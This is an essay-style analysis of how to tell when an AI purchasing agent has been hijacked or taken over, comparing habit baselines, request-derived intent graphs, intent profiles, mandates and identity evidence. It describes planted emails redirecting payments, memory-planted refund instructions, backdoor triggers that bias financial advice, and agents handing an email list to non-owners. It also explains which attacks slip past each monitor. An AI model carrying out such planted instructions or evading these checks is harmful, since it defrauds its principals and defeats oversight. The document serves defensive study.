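If all three hold, a departure is evidence of compromise. They don't have to hold every time. The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

*P*(departure | compromised) / *P*(departure | faithful)

The first two premises keep the bottom number small, and the third makes the top number large. By this measure, a flag from Shavit's cross-session baseline multiplied the odds of a takeover by almost five, but the odds of a hijack by only about 1.4. This gives the argument some support, at least for takeovers, but each premise has problems that better statistics would not fix.

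### From aims to traces

The purchasing manager wants parts to arrive on time at a fair price. This aim produces similar invoices, look-ups and payments every month, so the first premise is plausible. But it produced a very different trace when her supplier went bankrupt. Different aims can also produce the same trace. The bank would receive the same call whether she paid an invoice early to get a discount, to help a struggling supplier or to use up her budget.

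A recorded run may not be enough to infer an intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores a run for agency and gives it an "intention quotient". It draws a conclusion from the run alone only if the agency score is high enough and the quotient is clearly high or clearly low. Otherwise, it generates counterfactual scenarios, scores those as well and averages the results, which may still not provide enough evidence.

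An investigator could similarly replay Thursday's payment session in a sandbox, with the line about new bank details removed from the supplier's email. If the agent repeatedly paid the old account without that line and the new account with it, the line probably caused the change. A longer list of past payments could not show this. The replay would only show what influenced the agent, so the investigator would still have to find out what the manager wanted.

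Her wishes may not be settled either. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents with a simulated user whose intent is fixed, but acknowledges that real principals give incomplete or inconsistent instructions, change their preferences and can be influenced by how an agent frames a request. If the agent always presented early payment as the normal choice, the manager might keep agreeing to it, and the pattern in her record would then come partly from the agent.

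A defender of baselines can reply that a regularity is useful even if nobody knows the reason for it. If 95% of the manager's payments go to the same forty suppliers, a payment to anyone else deserves a second look, whatever her motives. This is a good reason to use a baseline to flag unusual payments, but the baseline wouldn't show whether she wanted them. The company would need another way to find that out.

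### What a faithful agent repeats

In its strongest form, the second premise says that a faithful agent behaves like its owner. The little evidence available on whether agents follow a description of a person is not encouraging. *MoltNet* (2026) compared agents' posts and comments on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with the interests in their persona descriptions and found a very weak match. The match weakened further over seven days, whereas people usually specialise as they spend more time in a community. This evidence is only indirect, because chatting on a social network is very different from delegated work such as paying invoices.

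The claim that a faithful agent resembles its own earlier work for the same person is easier to defend. It is usually true while the person's requests and circumstances stay the same, but a faithful agent has to change when they do. On Thursday, sending the deposit to the bankrupt supplier would have matched the agent's history best, but it would have seriously harmed the manager.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, has a more useful idea of faithfulness. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five of an agent's legal duties into events that software can check in a log of a negotiation:

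- **Loyalty:** never commit the principal to terms worse than their current limit.
- **Obedience:** stay within the authority granted and ask before exceeding it.
- **Confidentiality:** keep the principal's limit, weaknesses and sensitive facts private.
- **Candour:** make no false factual claims on the principal's behalf.
- **Diligence:** pursue the available remedies if the other side stonewalls.

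None of these duties requires an agent to act as before, and diligence may require it to do something new. If a supplier ignored three emails about a missing delivery, a diligent purchasing agent might write to a complaints department it had never contacted.

### What a compromised agent changes

The third premise is true of many attacks, because thieves often want things that the victim never asks for. But some attackers can get what they want through routine work. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers made requests to agents that belonged to other people. The agents refused an overtly suspicious request for their configuration files, but they carried out most of the requests. One agent gave a researcher a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails. Listing emails is normal work for a mail agent, so the type of call would not have shown that the wrong person was asking.

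Baselines might be useful even when they fail to detect an intruder, because they limit what he can do without raising an alarm. If the manager's baseline allows only her usual suppliers, accounts and amounts, an intruder can't easily pay himself. This may be the best argument for these systems, but it holds only if the intruder can't gradually retrain the baseline, and if the baseline includes the details that matter, such as the payee, which many of the proposed measurements leave out.

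### Familiar and wanted are different things

The table separates two questions that the argument runs together.

| | The manager wants it | The manager does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The agent pays a regular supplier's monthly invoice on the due date. | The agent pays a regular supplier's usual invoice for a delivery that never arrived. |
| **Unfamiliar** | From a hotel, she tells the agent to pay a new supplier's deposit after the old one goes bankrupt. | A planted email makes the agent send the payroll files to an outside address. |

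A baseline sorts events by whether they resemble the manager's past behaviour, but she cares about whether she wants them to happen. It is a good guide to what she wants only when most events are either familiar and wanted or unfamiliar and unwanted. An attacker who knows about the baseline will try to make unwanted actions look familiar, and the manager's most urgent requests are likely to look unfamiliar even though she wants them carried out. Changing the threshold changes which events count as familiar, but it doesn't help the company determine which ones she wants.

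A fraudster might copy a regular supplier's invoice and change only the account number. The agent would then follow its usual steps at the usual hour and pay the usual amount, so the payment would resemble past ones. Checking the account number against the supplier register would catch the change, unless someone had altered the register too.

A colleague could use a manager's unlocked laptop to tell her agent to approve an overpriced order for parts they both buy from the same supplier. If she places similar orders, his would fit her baseline. More data about the agent's calls would not help distinguish his order from hers, because the difference is in who gave the instruction.

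The manager might also become dishonest. She sets up a company with a friend and tells the agent to pay the company's invoices. The first payments look unfamiliar, so the system asks her to confirm them. She does, and the baseline then counts them as normal. The agent is not compromised, because it is doing what its principal wants and nobody else has influenced it, but her employer is the victim. *Governing AI Agent Behavior* (Copty, Haiby and Hen, 2026) describes how an agent can follow a user's instructions and still violate the intentions of the organisation or the developer.

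The deposit to the new supplier shows the opposite problem. It was the first request of its kind, but the manager did want it. A baseline could learn that she sometimes takes on new suppliers, but then a fraudster's company would also look more normal.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

A model can also contain a hidden fault that has no effect until something triggers it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the example of a financial advice agent. An attacker tampers with its training so that a particular code string changes its behaviour. The string is absent during testing, so the agent gives sound advice, but the live system's instructions contain it, and there the agent slightly favours certain securities. No single recommendation is obviously wrong, but the harm adds up over thousands of conversations.

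If the company builds its baseline from the live system, the bias counts as normal behaviour from the start. Comparing live runs with test runs might reveal the bias if it is larger than the agent's usual variation. If the trigger were a date six months after launch, the baseline would not contain the bias, but it would give no warning before that date. Runtime attestation would not help either, because the weights the company approved already contain the fault.

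According to Chu, Hubinger and colleagues found in experiments that standard safety training does not remove such triggers. The survey also reports that a detector based on changes in the meaning of a model's output was 92.5% accurate on known examples. That is promising, but a company doesn't know which trigger to test for.

An attacker can get a similar delay by planting text in an agent's memory. In another of Chu's examples, a customer sends a support agent a receipt with an instruction in microscopic print to remember that one user's refunds above $500 need no verification. Six weeks later, the agent approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show a routine ticket and a routine refund, so the company would have to trace the memory between the two sessions to find the attack.

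### Starting from the request

Instead of comparing a call with the past, software can ask whether it serves the current task. Shavit's request check does this with what he calls an intent graph, a plan of the goals that a request involves. A language model writes the plan before the agent has read any emails or files. It receives the request, the agent's standing instructions and the list of available tools, and it follows three rules:

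- Include only tools that the request plausibly needs.
- Restrict an argument only if the request itself determines its value.
- Require one step before another only if the later step needs the earlier result, or if the user stated the order.

For "pay whatever is due this week", the plan might contain three goals: find the invoices, look up the accounts and make the payments. Planted text can't add a tool to this plan, because the model that writes it never reads the text. Ordinary code then checks every call:

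1. It blocks the call if the tool is not in the plan, or if a required earlier step is missing.
2. It flags the call if the arguments break a restriction.
3. It blocks the call if it would open the way to certain administrative actions. This check never caught a malicious call in the tests.
4. It flags the call if its text overlaps with a call that failed one of the other checks in the previous 30 seconds.

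These checks take a median of 5.7 millionths of a second per call. A planted instruction to email the company's contacts to a stranger would fail the first check, because the plan includes no tool for sending email.

However, a planted change of bank details might pass the request check. The manager asked for payments without giving account numbers, so the plan would leave the account number unrestricted. In the tests, 61% of the goals had no restrictions on arguments. If the payment is otherwise usual, it can get past the habit baseline too.

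*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) helps explain why this case is difficult. Whether an action is appropriate depends partly on who originated the request, who receives the result and what the user delegated. The originator is often unclear, since an account number from the supplier register and one from a stranger's email look the same in a payment call. Even if software records the source correctly, something still has to judge whether the action is legitimate, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement, such as by describing the new account as an urgent correction that will prevent a late fee.

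The request check also interrupts a lot of legitimate work. Shavit measured this by replaying old runs of 76 test tasks. The table shows how many attacks would still succeed at their first harmful step, and how many harmless tasks would have at least one call flagged or blocked. A blocked call also counts as flagged.

| Version of the check | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
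|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.7% | – | – |
| Permitted tools only | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Full check, including order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, exempting look-ups of the user's own data | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

Incomplete plans cause many of the unnecessary blocks. About 15% of harmless runs needed a tool that the plan had left out. Enforcing the order of steps stopped a few more attacks but almost doubled the share of harmless tasks blocked. Shavit had a reasoning model review the flags from the last version in the table, using only one set of plans. This reduced the share of harmless tasks flagged from 27.6% to 21.1%.

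If forty buyers each made five requests a day, a rate of 25.4% would mean about 51 flagged requests a day out of 200. Payment runs may be easier to plan than the benchmark's tasks, but the company would have to test that. In the replays, a blocked agent is also assumed to give up, but a real one might find another route to the same harm or another way to finish a harmless task.

A simpler defence, a filter that comes with the benchmark, did almost as well. It has a language model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. In full runs, it reduced successful attacks to 6.5% without reducing the number of harmless tasks completed. Shavit does not claim to beat it, because full runs and replays measure different things.

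### Starting from the agent's purpose

In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) compare an agent's actions with the job it is supposed to do. They build an Intent Profile from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, which take priority in that order if they conflict. The profile lists the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data and boundaries.

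The profile doesn't use the user's request as a source, because the user may be mistaken or malicious. This is useful against a dishonest manager. If company policy requires two quotes before paying a new supplier, her instruction to pay her friend's company without them violates the profile, even if she has confirmed ten such payments before. The researchers call any violation of the profile "Intent Drift", so the term covers a single bad call as well as gradual change.

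Their first experiment tested whether a profile helps a language model classify requests. They used 887 artificial requests to 35 invented agents, in four classes: benign requests, harmless requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to misuse the agent for another job, and malicious requests. They fixed each label before a language model wrote the request. A second model then rejected unsuitable examples, and a manual review of 100 accepted examples found that 98 were labelled correctly.

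The results use the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class.

| What the classifier received | Average F1 over four classes | F1 for harmless requests outside the job |
|---|---|---|
| The request and its context | 43% | 2% |
| The same, plus the policies and configuration as written | 45% | 8% |
| The same request and context, plus the Intent Profile | 79% | 76% |

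The classifiers in the last two rows had access to the same information, so most of the difference between their results seems to come from organising it into a profile. Without the profile, the classifier labelled more than half of the harmless requests outside the agent's job as benign. However, the same model approved the examples and wrote the profiles, so the profiles may fit the labels unusually well.

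The second experiment used 10,536 runs from AgentDojo, in which software could check whether a planted instruction had achieved its goal. A monitor reached an AUROC of 0.949 with the Intent Profile and 0.897 with the agent's raw configuration. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares actions with the user's request, reached 0.909.

The ranking changes at the researchers' fixed alarm threshold, where 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were right, compared with 75.9% for the profile monitor, although the profile monitor caught slightly more of the successful attacks. These figures imply roughly 100 false alarms for AlignmentCheck and 740 for the profile monitor. Only 97 runs contained no attack, so almost all the runs that could produce a false alarm were failed attacks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

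In the third experiment, Copty and colleagues used the profile to rewrite or block requests, earlier messages and tool results before they reached a simulated agent. The agent responded correctly to 85% of requests on average across the four classes, compared with 78% for an existing filter and 69% with no protection. On malicious requests, the profile method and the filter both scored 66%. With the profile, the agent completed 91% of benign requests, down from 97% without protection, so failures tripled. One language model simulated the agent and another judged its responses, so the effect on a working agent is still unknown.

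### Why the two kinds of check miss different attacks

If a colleague types "pay Hallam's invoice" on the manager's laptop, Shavit's request check accepts the payment, because the plan comes from the colleague's own words. The Intent Profile stays the same whoever is typing, but it describes the agent's job, so it would also accept an ordinary purchase by a colleague.

A habit baseline compares calls with the manager's own past behaviour, so it can detect a change of person, but only over many calls. It barely reacts to a single hijacked call.

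Better versions of these checks would still miss the same cases. A more accurate plan would still follow the intruder's request, and a longer history would not make a single bad call a larger part of the session. Shavit therefore argues that his explanation of why the request check misses takeovers holds however strong the behavioural detector is.

Agents sometimes act without a recent request. *Artificial Id* (2026) considers agents that work under a standing delegation and choose their next action as conditions change. Suppose the manager told her agent in January to keep the warehouse stocked, and it orders parts in June. The request check could compare the order only with a five-month-old instruction that permits almost any purchase. *Artificial Id* recommends recording which agent started each action, which part of the delegation covered it, which tool or credential it used and what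 changed as a result. An auditor could then check each action against the delegation, if the delegation was specific enough.

### Tying intent to a standing role

Shavit suggests tying the intent graph to the principal's standing role instead of the current request. A takeover would then show up as a departure from the principal's established intent. He did not test this, and its success would depend on where the description of the role came from.

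If the software learned the role from past traces, the role would still be a baseline of habits, and the software would still flag the new supplier. If it used a job description, all forty buyers would have the same role, so it would accept a colleague's requests. To improve on both, the model would need facts about this manager that she or her employer had stated.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a mandate as a record of what an agent may do for its principal, including the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal creates it by authorising the agent and can revoke it. Even a device setting can be a minimal mandate if someone sets it to give the device a task. A year of regular payments shows what happened, not what the manager authorised, so it is not a mandate.

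Her mandate might let the agent buy machine parts until December, at up to $20,000 per order. It might allow new suppliers once a second person has verified their bank details, and require her approval for deposits. Thursday's payment would be legitimate if it met those conditions, even though it was made late in the evening and had no precedent.

The mandate would also have to specify who may give instructions. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants whose work affects several people, distinguishes three questions: whom the assistant represents, whether an instruction is valid for that person, and whether the resulting action is within scope. If a colleague covers for the manager during her leave, the mandate should name him and give the dates. It should also specify whether the manager or her employer takes priority if they conflict,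 which the review leaves to future work.

The baseline would also need to include the person's private limits. If she has paid between $80 and $95 for a part, her history does not show whether she would pay $100. An agent with a duty of loyalty needs to know the most she would pay, and one with a duty of confidentiality must not reveal it to the supplier.

Changes to the mandate should also require fresh proof of identity, because an intruder at the manager's laptop would otherwise start by widening it. Even then, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* warns that what the principal meant may differ from what the agent understood, and that difference will carry into the agent's later behaviour. A narrow mandate would also cause false alarms when the manager needed something new, and broadening it to avoid them would let an intruder do more without setting off an alarm.

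Researchers could test the proposal by recording real people and switching the person partway through a session. Some switches should be between people with the same job, and others between people with different jobs. The test should also include first-time requests that the principals later confirm. The role model might flag a salesperson who asks the purchasing agent for payroll data but accept another buyer who places an ordinary order. If it caught only intruders with different jobs, ordinary access rules might do nearly as well.

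### Evidence of identity beside behaviour

A colleague can produce the same trace as the manager, so evidence of who is asking has to come from somewhere else. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, make a similar argument about finding AI agents that employees run without permission. They separate a program's behaviour *β*, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, from its identities *ι*, such as the names of the software and the services it contacts. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). For any detector *f* that uses only behaviour,

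*f*(*β*(*a*)) = *f*(*β*(*b*)),

so it must flag both programs or neither.

In Canale and Soulis's experiment, an agent script contacted a language model and ran commands on the computer. Its twin ran the same script but contacted an ordinary software service. Two rules that used only behaviour flagged all three twins. Their detector, which also identified the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found all 12 artificial agents in most of its five runs. They say the test is too small to rank detectors, and they corrected two of their detector's rules after seeing earlier results. They also accept that richer behavioural data, such as detailed timing, might separate real agents from other software.

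The same logic applies to the purchasing agent if *ι* includes the person giving the instruction. A session by the manager and an identical one by her colleague are twins, so a detector that uses only the calls cannot tell them apart. A fresh login or a confirmation on her phone could distinguish them, and so could differences in how the two people type if the colleague used her keyboard.

Evidence of identity also has limits. Canale and Soulis point out that a connection to a language model does not show that a program acts on the computer, so they look for both. Likewise, a login shows that the manager is present, but a planted email can hijack her agent while she is there. The evidence can also expire. Their detector recognises some services from a temporary record of network look-ups that lasts between one and five minutes, and it missed one agent in two of the five runs because the record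 had expired. Similarly, a login at 9 a.m. is weak evidence of who is using the manager's laptop at 4 p.m.
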